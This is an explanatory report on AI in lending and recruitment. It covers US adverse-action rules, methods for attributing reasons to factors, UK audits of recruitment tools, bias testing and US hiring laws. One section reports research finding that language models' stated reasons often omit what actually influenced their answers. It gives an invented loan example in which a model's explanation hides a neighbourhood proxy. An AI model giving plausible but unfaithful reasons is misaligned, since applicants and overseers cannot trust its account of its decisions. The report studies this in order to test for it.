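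In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents, including one on algorithmic scores for hiring, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to reduce compliance burdens and said it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary did not change, and that the bureau did not criticise any particular interpretation in the notice (NCLC (2025)). This seems right as a matter of law. In practice, a lender that sends out vague reasons has less to fear from the CFPB than in 2023, though applicants can still sue.

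Liput (2026) wrote in a trade-press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that the bureau had issued a Circular 2026-03 on AI refusals on 5 May. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no such document, although the page may omit circulars. The 2022 circular has a very similar number and content, and Liput, who runs a risk-management company, may have mixed up the two, so lenders would be unwise to rely on the column.

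### Working out the reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors and refuses anyone who scores below 500. An applicant scores 410. The lender has to pick the main reasons for the refusal, and to do that it needs a reference to compare the applicant's points with. For example, 90 points for payment record means little without knowing what other people get.

The commentary describes two acceptable references for each factor: the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the average points of all applicants. The lender subtracts the applicant's points from the reference, and the factors with the largest gaps become the reasons for refusal. The figures here are invented.

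| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 90 | 120 | 30 | 165 | 75 |
| Share of card limits in use | 70 | 115 | 45 | 125 | 55 |
| Time in current job | 60 | 80 | 20 | 85 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 80 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 110 | 100 | −10 | 95 | −15 |
| Total | 410 | 505 | 95 | 560 | 150 |

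When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, their biggest problem is card use, followed by payment record, time in the job and recent applications. When they are compared with everyone, payment record comes first. Both rankings are accurate and lawful, but the applicant would fix different things first depending on which one they received.

The notice also doesn't show how much would have to change. If the applicant matched the average for applicants who just passed on card use and payment record, the total would rise to 485, still too low for approval. It would reach 505 only if the score for time in the job improved as well. A German consumer can do this kind of calculation with SCHUFA's published points, but an American usually gets only the names of the factors.

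### When the factors do not simply add up

The subtraction is exact because each factor contributes its points regardless of the others. In models built from decision trees, a factor's effect can depend on the others. For example, compared with the reference applicant, missed payments alone might lower the score by 30 points and heavy card use alone by 45, but the two together by 135. An analyst who starts with the reference applicant and adds missed payments first will attribute 30 points to them and the remaining 105 to card use. An analyst who adds card use first will attribute 45 points to it and 90 to missed payments.

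Shapley values, a method from game theory, settle this by averaging each input's effect over every possible order. Missed payments then account for 60 points and card use for 75, which still add up to 135. A real model may have hundreds of inputs and far too many orders to try, so software uses faster methods. The results also depend on the reference and on how the software handles inputs that tend to move together, such as total debt and card use.

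FinRegLab, an American research organisation, tested such tools with Stanford researchers in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They checked whether the factors identified by seven companies' products and by open-source methods were connected with a model's refusals. Only some tools identified these factors well, and none was best for every purpose. The products have surely changed since then, but the result still counts against the idea that ECOA rules out complex models. A lender can use a complex model if it tests the explanation tool as carefully as the model itself.

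### Why a language model's stated reason may be wrong

The reasons a language model writes for refusing credit may not match what led to the refusal, however fluent they are. Asking for the reasons before the decision helps only partly, because the model may then use what it has written, but factors it left out can still influence the result.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave two models reasoning questions and added a bias to the prompt, such as a user's remark that a wrong answer seemed right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' written explanations almost never mentioned the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on models that write out long reasoning before they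 answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and that from DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Those models are now old, and neither experiment used loan files. A newer model might explain its decisions more accurately, or it might produce inaccurate explanations that are more convincing. A lender can test the stated reasons by changing one detail of a file at a time and checking whether the decision changes.

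Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant and gives "short time in current job" as the reason. Because the model's answers can vary, the lender submits the original file and each altered version 200 times each. The numbers are again invented.

| Version of the file | Approvals out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Six years in current job instead of one | 86 |
| 30 per cent of card limits in use instead of 85 | 156 |
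| Address in a different neighbourhood | 104 |

The stated reason hardly matters, since six extra approvals could easily be chance. Card use matters a great deal and should have come first in the notice. Changing the address added 24 approvals, more than chance would usually produce, but the model's explanation never included it. Neighbourhood often correlates with race in the United States, so a lender checking the stated reason would also have found possible racial discrimination.

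The test can mislead a lender when either of two old defaults is enough for a refusal. Removing one doesn't change the decision, so the lender may wrongly conclude that defaults don't matter. Some changes also create implausible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Free text makes testing harder still, because a lender can change the job history in one field while a note elsewhere in the file still refers to the old one.

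The CFPB's commentary distinguishes scoring systems, where the reasons for a refusal must be factors the system scored, from judgmental ones, where they must be factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". A language model that reads a file much as a loan officer would fits neither description well, because it assigns no points and isn't a person. The general requirement to give accurate reasons still applies to it.

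The easiest solution is to use the language model only to extract income figures and leave the decision to a scorecard. If the scorecard refuses the loan, the reasons also come from the scorecard, because the commentary requires them to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. A misread income could still cause a wrongful refusal, but if the notice gives income as a reason, the applicant has a fair chance of noticing the error.

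### Racial bias and the end of the effects test

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main results, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate as white applicants, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores.

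Adding an instruction to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging, but the researchers told the models each applicant's race, which a lender would not normally do. An instruction that stops a model from using a stated race may not stop it from using a neighbourhood or a name, so the lender would have to test those separately. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models.

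Until this year, federal rules gave lenders a strong reason to run such tests. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful one could not reasonably meet. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the CFPB removed the effects test in a rule of 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July. Under the new commentary, using a neutral criterion is illegal only if it acts as a proxy for a characteristic such as race and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that ground.

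A machine-learning model can find a proxy for race without anyone intending it to. The old rule covered unintended proxies, but the new one apparently does not. A lender that discovered the proxy and kept using it would be in a weaker legal position, which gives lenders an incentive not to look. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text never provided for an effects test. NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the act as allowing one for 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times during that period without objecting.

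The change does not affect the duty to give reasons for a refusal. Mortgage lenders also still face claims about discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, and several states have their own rules for other loans. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls this combination a compliance minefield. For that reason alone, a bank that lends nationwide may well keep testing its models.

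Courts may yet tighten or loosen the rules on lending discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the federal rule, and two more organisations filed a similar suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule on discriminatory effects, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

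### Bank supervisors leave generative AI out

Banks must also satisfy supervisors concerned with the safety of the bank itself. From 2011, the main guidance on testing models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

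Under SR 26-2, a bank should check that a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps its code secret. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices.

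A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models are still covered, so a bank that scores borrowers with decision trees has federal guidance on how to validate its model, but one that uses a language model does not. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

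Some see the exclusion as permission for banks to adopt language models without fitting them into a validation process designed for statistical models. In a report covered by Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, the OCC supported efforts to integrate AI into banks' core functions, provided the banks managed the risks.

The gap may instead deter banks. A risk committee that wants to approve a language model for lending has no accepted standard to cite, and would have to defend its own if something went wrong. The footnote tells banks to work out suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must sort out many of the problems themselves. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the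 risks with or without guidance.

Validating a language model for credit would be difficult under any standard. A bank would normally test the model on old loans by comparing its outputs with later defaults. But if the model was trained on recent text, that text may include information about which industries and towns did badly after those loans were made, which would make the model look better than it is. The bank also can't inspect the training data of most frontier models. A developer's update may invalidate months of testing, though the bank can avoid this by hosting an open-weight model itself.

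Events since April slightly favour the cautious reading. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026, citing Reuters). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). A bank that took the footnote as permission could still face an examiner's questions without knowing which answers would be acceptable.

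The OCC has since begun to fill the gap with a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", explicitly including credit decisions (OCC (2026)). The framework covers human control, testing, vendors, documentation and extensions to model risk management, and it sorts uses into illustrative risk tiers. The April footnote therefore matters less than it first appeared to, at least for the national banks that the OCC supervises. The agencies also promised in April to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

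It is harder to establish how banks use language models. In the spring the OCC wrote that banks "may consider expanding" generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). That wording suggests that few banks were then using such AI to approve or refuse loans. The later framework lists credit decisions alongside fraud detection, payments and customer service. This shows that the OCC wants its examiners to be prepared for these uses, but not how common they are.

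ECOA is probably a bigger obstacle to using language models in loan refusals than the missing standard is. A bank does not have to give reasons under ECOA when it uses a language model to sort documents or flag suspicious payments. If the model helps to turn down an applicant, the bank must give true reasons within 30 days, whatever its supervisors think of the model.

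## British audits of recruitment tools and the data needed to test for bias

American lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal, but rejected job applicants often hear nothing, and few outsiders see how recruitment software works. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, wrote in *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* that companies usually guard such information jealously. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the audits tested compliance with duties very close to the European ones.

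The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes tools that search databases for people to approach, score CVs, or grade games, written answers and video interviews. The auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed staff and checked records. They left out generative AI, so their findings provide little evidence about language models that write or reason about applications. The audits were voluntary, so suppliers with worse practices may have stayed away.

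### What the auditors found

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from just a name. One supplier's candidate search tool guessed these traits and let recruiters filter groups in or out of the results. An outside company ran the tool's only bias test, using artificial data.

Several suppliers had copied people's profiles in bulk from job networking sites and social media, mostly without those people knowing. One supplier promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted the one-year period whenever it updated them, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

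Most suppliers tested accuracy, but one had launched its tool on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The ICO accepted this because the tool gave only indicative grades that trained managers could change. It would not usually accept such a low standard from a tool that rejected people by itself.

Many suppliers trained one central model on data about candidates from all their customers. This makes a supplier a controller for the training, but several had called themselves processors and tried to leave compliance to the employers. Others built a separate version for each employer, trained only on data about that employer's candidates, and so remained processors. Data protection law therefore favours separate models. These models may be less accurate because each learns from fewer people, and a small employer may never have enough applicants to test its version for bias.

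### What suppliers changed

The audits led to 296 recommendations. Suppliers accepted 97 per cent of them in full and the rest in part.

There is less evidence of what the audited companies did next. In a press statement (ICO, 2024), the regulator said it had confirmed that the companies implemented its recommendations. According to the full report, however, the ICO followed up only with certain organisations that had serious outstanding problems, and confirmed that they had worked "towards implementing" the recommendations. One audited company said in the press statement that it was still working on the agreed changes. These statements do not show whether the tools' scores became fairer.

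The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a chapter of its March 2026 report on employers, found that most of the tools those employers used asked candidates an optional demographic question at the end. The employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. The ICO had told suppliers to do this in 2024, but some were already doing it, so the audits may be only part of the reason for the practice.

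### Why a test for bias needs sensitive data

A model that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices behind them. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes how a British medical school in the 1980s trained a program on its staff's earlier admissions decisions. The program then discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had done.

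Applicants and employers can both miss such discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only their own result and the employer sees only a ranked list. Only a comparison of the groups' pass rates would reveal it.

Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnicity and disability are special-category data, so an employer needs an exception to record the latter two. British law has one for monitoring equality of opportunity, and candidates can also give explicit consent in an optional survey. The law therefore allows employers to test recruitment tools for bias, but makes the test depend on asking candidates for information they may not give.

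Some suppliers guess candidates' characteristics instead of asking for them. The ICO treats a deliberate guess about someone's ethnicity as special-category data, so the supplier needs the same justification as if it had asked. The auditors found that suppliers often had no such justification and had not told candidates that they were guessing. The guesses covered only gender, age and broad ethnic groups such as "white", "black" and "Asian", which left disability untested. The ICO concluded that guessed data is too inaccurate for monitoring bias and therefore doesn't comply with the law.

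Some suppliers instead removed demographic details and clues to them from the input. This fits data minimisation, but a gap in a CV may still reveal maternity leave or illness, and nobody can tell whether the removal worked without data on the groups. An employer could also reuse its equality data on new staff. The ICO considers this more accurate than guessing but probably unlawful, because the employer collected the data for another purpose. The data would also cover only the people who got the job.

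### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Many of the audited suppliers used the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. This is an American rule of thumb, and passing it is no defence under British equality law.

In an invented example, 800 white and 200 Black people apply for a job. The recruitment tool passes half of the white applicants and 35 per cent of the Black applicants. The supplier guesses each applicant's ethnicity from their name. It labels 80 of the Black applicants as white and 80 of the white applicants as Black, so its guesses are correct for 84 per cent of applicants.

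| Labels used | "White" applicants who passed | "Black" applicants who passed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ethnicity | 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 15 points | 0.70 |
| Guessed from names | 388 of 800 (48.5%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 7.5 points | 0.85 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule with the true labels but passes with the guessed ones, although its decisions about every applicant are the same. The group labelled Black now contains 80 white people, 40 of whom passed, which raises its pass rate. The 80 Black people in the other group lower that group's pass rate.

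When wrong labels are equally common among those who passed and those who failed, the measured gap equals the true gap times a multiplier. The multiplier is the share of correct labels in one group plus the share in the other, minus one. Here 90 per cent of the "white" labels and 60 per cent of the "Black" labels are correct, so the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and the measured gap is half the true one. If the supplier assigned the same number of labels at random, the multiplier would be zero and the tool would look fair whatever the true gap.

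Guessed labels can sometimes reveal discrimination. If the tool marked people down because their names sounded Black, labels based on names would identify the people it harmed, and could show the whole gap or even exaggerate it.

The supplier could also correct for the errors by dividing the measured gap by 0.5. But to know that number, it must ask some applicants for their ethnicity, the data it was trying to avoid collecting, and compare the answers with its guesses.

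An optional survey may yield too few answers for a reliable test. If 40 per cent of the Black applicants answer, the supplier has data on 80 people. Even if they are typical, chance alone could put their pass rate anywhere from about 25 to 45 per cent, so the survey may not show whether the tool meets the four-fifths threshold, which is 40 per cent in this example. Combining several rounds of recruitment would give a more precise estimate, if the tool stayed the same throughout. Applicants who expect discrimination may also be less willing to answer.

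### The AI Act's exception for bias testing

The EU's AI Act does not apply to purely British recruitment, but its original text lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

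That left out the employer, who often has the best data, since a tool that was fair to the supplier's test group may be unfair to a particular company's applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act amendments, including on special-category data, on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The amendments became law in July. Before relying on them, an employer would need to check that the adopted conditions cover its own test.

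The case for a broad exception allowing companies to use sensitive data to test for bias is that the alternatives are poor. Testers who guess which demographic group each applicant belongs to can miss half of the gap between groups, and removing clues about group membership from CVs leaves nobody able to check the result. A company that must choose between breaching privacy and using an untested tool will probably use the untested tool, because applicants are unlikely to discover the bias.

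However, every organisation that uses the exception creates another store of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. The British audits found that one supplier had put its ethnicity labels into a recruiter's search filter. A broad exception would also give any AI company a respectable reason to collect such data, without requiring it to test for bias. Strict limits on access and reuse address the risk of misuse better than a narrow list of who may test, because employers left off the list would still use the tools.

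### Britain relaxes its rules on automated decisions

The UK used to prohibit solely automated decisions with the same three exceptions as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this from 5 February 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. Employers may now let software reject applicants if they inform the applicants and let them challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply only to decisions based partly or entirely on special-category data, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, another chapter of the March 2026 report.

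The stricter rules for special-category data affect the choice of system. A scored test of typing speed or arithmetic contains no such data, so an employer can automate it as long as the safeguards are in place. Using a language model to reject people based on their whole CVs could trigger the stricter rules, because of the sensitive details CVs contain.

The ICO also treats some simple rules as outside the law on automated decisions. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or a required qualification, and reject anyone who answers no. The ICO says this is not a "decision", because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. Requiring an unnecessary qualification could still exclude thousands of good applicants, who would have none of that law's safeguards.

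It is too early to tell how the new Act has affected hiring, because the ICO gathered its evidence between March 2025 and January 2026, before the law changed. The evidence came from more than 30 employers (37, according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*). According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, many were probably already making solely automated decisions, and many did not realise it. The old prohibition had evidently not stopped them, so the Act may have legalised existing practice more than it encouraged new automation. Some employers had stopped using automated recruitment, but they said this was because they no longer had a business need for it.

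Human review is often missing because it takes time, and saving that time is the main reason employers buy recruitment software. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one recruiter 833 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work. To avoid the rules on automated decisions, the company would need meaningful human involvement for every candidate at every stage, including the thousands it rejects early.

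Another employer used a chat-based test that marked candidates green, amber or red. A red mark did not necessarily rule a candidate out, but the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates marked red. If reviewers never do, the software is probably making the decision.

The ICO lets employers openly treat the decision as automated, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). For applicants, an openly automated decision with a working appeal may be better than a reviewer who approves everything. But the ICO found that employers who did not think they were automating decisions had not set up the required safeguards, although many had ordinary complaints procedures to build on.

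The ICO has relied mostly on persuasion. It wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and all of them promised improvements, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). It also consulted on new guidance until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year and then a statutory code, but on 13 November the ICO still described the guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Replacing a prohibition with a right to complain makes the law depend more on the regulator acting on complaints.

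In the EU, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has also chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Who answers for a language model in recruitment

A company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model has to vouch for a model it did not make. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. In their example, a general-purpose model extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well they match and helps produce a shortlist, but recruiters make the final choice. The researchers turned the AI Act's main duties for such a system into 94 checks and 488 questions.

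The company that builds the recruitment system, here the bank, must prove that the system complies, even if someone else developed the model. The bank's personnel department, as the user, must oversee the system and explain its role to applicants who ask. The model's developer has to give the bank only general documentation. Its detailed account of how it trained the model and why it made the main design choices goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

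The builder can meet some duties without access to the model's internals. It can submit the same CV under different names, or remove one item at a time and see how the score changes. A lender can test a loan file in much the same way. It is harder to explain how the model arrives at a score, or to show that next month's version will behave like this month's. Punzi and colleagues list the kinds of evidence a builder could collect, and the additional evidence available for open models.

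| Duty | Evidence a builder can collect for any model | What an open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Justify which details of a CV should count | Prompts, expert opinion, tests that remove details | Analysis of how much weight the model gives each feature |
| Keep records that reveal risks | Logs of inputs and outputs, alerts when groups' results diverge | Regular tests against performance benchmarks |
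| Help recruiters question a score | Explanations based on the system's outputs | Explanations based on the model's internal representation of the text |
| Cope with faults and changes in the model | Version control, a fallback system, monitoring | Internal tests that catch a decline after the model changes |

Some entries in the right-hand column seem to overstate the advantage of an open model, since a builder can also run benchmarks on a closed one. A clearer advantage is that a builder hosting an open model itself controls the updates. Even then, nobody can read the reason for a score directly from the model's parameters, so an open model only narrows the gap in information.

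Contracts could help. The Act calls for the developer and the builder to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. But a bank has little power to make a large AI company reveal trade secrets, and the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary model terms that the Act provides for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, and its documentation form gives builders little more than the legal minimum.

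This is a legal analysis, so it doesn't show that tools built on closed models make worse decisions. The researchers have not yet tested their questions with users in a working recruitment system, and no job applicants took part in the project. They note that companies choose closed models partly because they perform better, but the comparisons they cite date from 2024. Still, the duties they describe favour a model the builder can inspect and keep unchanged. As in lending, an employer could also limit the language model to extracting facts and use a simpler method for scoring.

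### What workers learn from access requests

Everyone covered by the GDPR can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, and workers have used this right to find out how software is used to manage them. The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to Europe's unions, studied four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful legal claims. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes several of these disputes.

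Six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information on how its systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to hand over specified data and explain certain automated decisions.

In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that people had been involved in the decisions, but the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The ICO's example of the red marks also concerns whether human involvement is meaningful, which the court in the Uber case decided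 using evidence about individual workers.

The institute's researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, then asked how the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have affected these cases. A company could have resisted an access request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The proposed change to Article 22 would also have helped Uber defend its automated fraud detection, though the Council deleted that change from its draft in February.

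The study comes from the union side. It examines successful cases, so it cannot show how often access requests uncover anything. Its argument about evidence is still convincing, because the employer holds the records and the worker has to prove the abuse.

Job applicants have the same right, but it helps them less because an applicant may receive only a single score, whereas a driver can compare the data with months of work. One person's file can show a wrong qualification or a guessed ethnicity, but not that the tool rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. Unions and civil society organisations told the ICO they wanted employers to monitor and report combined results as standard practice. Applicants could also pool their files through a union, but they would first have to find one another, and the employer would still hold the data on everyone who passed the screening.

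## American hiring laws and the systems they leave out

New York City requires some employers to publish how their recruitment tools treat different groups, information that British applicants can't get. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. California and Colorado have their own rules on automated decisions, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

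Whether these rules apply depends on both what the tool is and how an employer uses it, so an employer can avoid some of them by using the same software differently.

### Three definitions of a covered tool

New York City's Local Law 144 covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other evidence.

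The output must also be "simplified", which means something like a score, tag or ranking (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). This requirement may exclude a language model that writes a paragraph about each candidate, even if the recruiter interviews only the people whose paragraphs are favorable.

California's privacy regulator instead bases coverage on the reviewer's role. Its rules apply when a business uses a technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement". According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the European idea of meaningful human review.

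An earlier draft of California's rules also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The final rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. Four invented examples show how far the New York and California tests differ.

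| How the employer uses the software | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below a cut-off, and nobody opens their files | Covered | Covered |
| Its score counts for 40 per cent, experience for 30 and a written test for 30. A trained recruiter studies all three and decides | Covered | Not covered |
| The same, but the score counts for 30 per cent and the others for 35 each | Not covered | Not covered |
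| A spreadsheet adds up points that staff chose and rejects people without review | Probably not covered | Covered |

Between the second and third rows, the employer cuts the score's weight by ten percentage points, and New York's law no longer applies. The model and any bias in it stay the same. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical models and only one would need an audit.

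An employer can avoid New York's law by using a hand-written points system. This doesn't work in California, where the law's definition can include even spreadsheets if they replace human decisions, according to the National Law Review. To avoid the California law, an employer has to add a capable reviewer instead of choosing a simpler model. It then also has a reason to buy software that helps the reviewer understand a score.

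Employers that use a covered tool in California will have to tell people before using it, give them access to information about it, and let them opt out. The opt-out requirement has some exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The first risk assessments are not due until 31 December 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

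Colorado's AI Act of 2024, once the most ambitious state law of its kind, never took effect. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Employers must still obey ordinary discrimination law, but they have one less reason to test a tool before buying it.

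Colorado's replacement law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. This seems broader than California's test, because a recommendation can influence a recruiter who reads every file. The 30 per cent score in the table might therefore count. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to work out which notices, records and review processes they will need. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay the law's start.

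### What a missing notice means

New York is the only one of the three with a record to examine. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York had posted 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

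The figures can't show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a notice might not use AI to screen people. It might use a score but give it less weight than experience, which the law exempts. It might send the notice by email, which the law allows, and the students would have missed it because they did not apply for the jobs. Or it might be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, has misjudged whether its tool is covered, or is hiding a bad audit.

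All of these look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When the team contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, since most of the companies had hired Cornell graduates.

An employer with a covered tool may prefer not to publish an audit of it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. A published audit with poor results could help rejected applicants win a discrimination claim for more than the fine, and the law gives the employer no protection against that. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

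Other employers gave up the tools. One company in the Cornell survey used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Michael Schulman, a lawyer who advises employers, described clients doing the same. Some worried that they would reach fewer diverse candidates without the tools, because industries such as private equity used to recruit through alumni groups and word of mouth. This evidence is thin because it comes from one survey reply and one lawyer. But if it is typical, the law sometimes led employers to rely on human judgment, which no law requires anyone to audit, instead of a tool that an auditor could test.

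### What the published audits measure

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares the groups' pass rates, the method many of the British suppliers used. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's figure by the highest group's figure to get an "impact ratio". Employers must report ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but need not report them by age or disability. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule and may lead to a discrimination claim.

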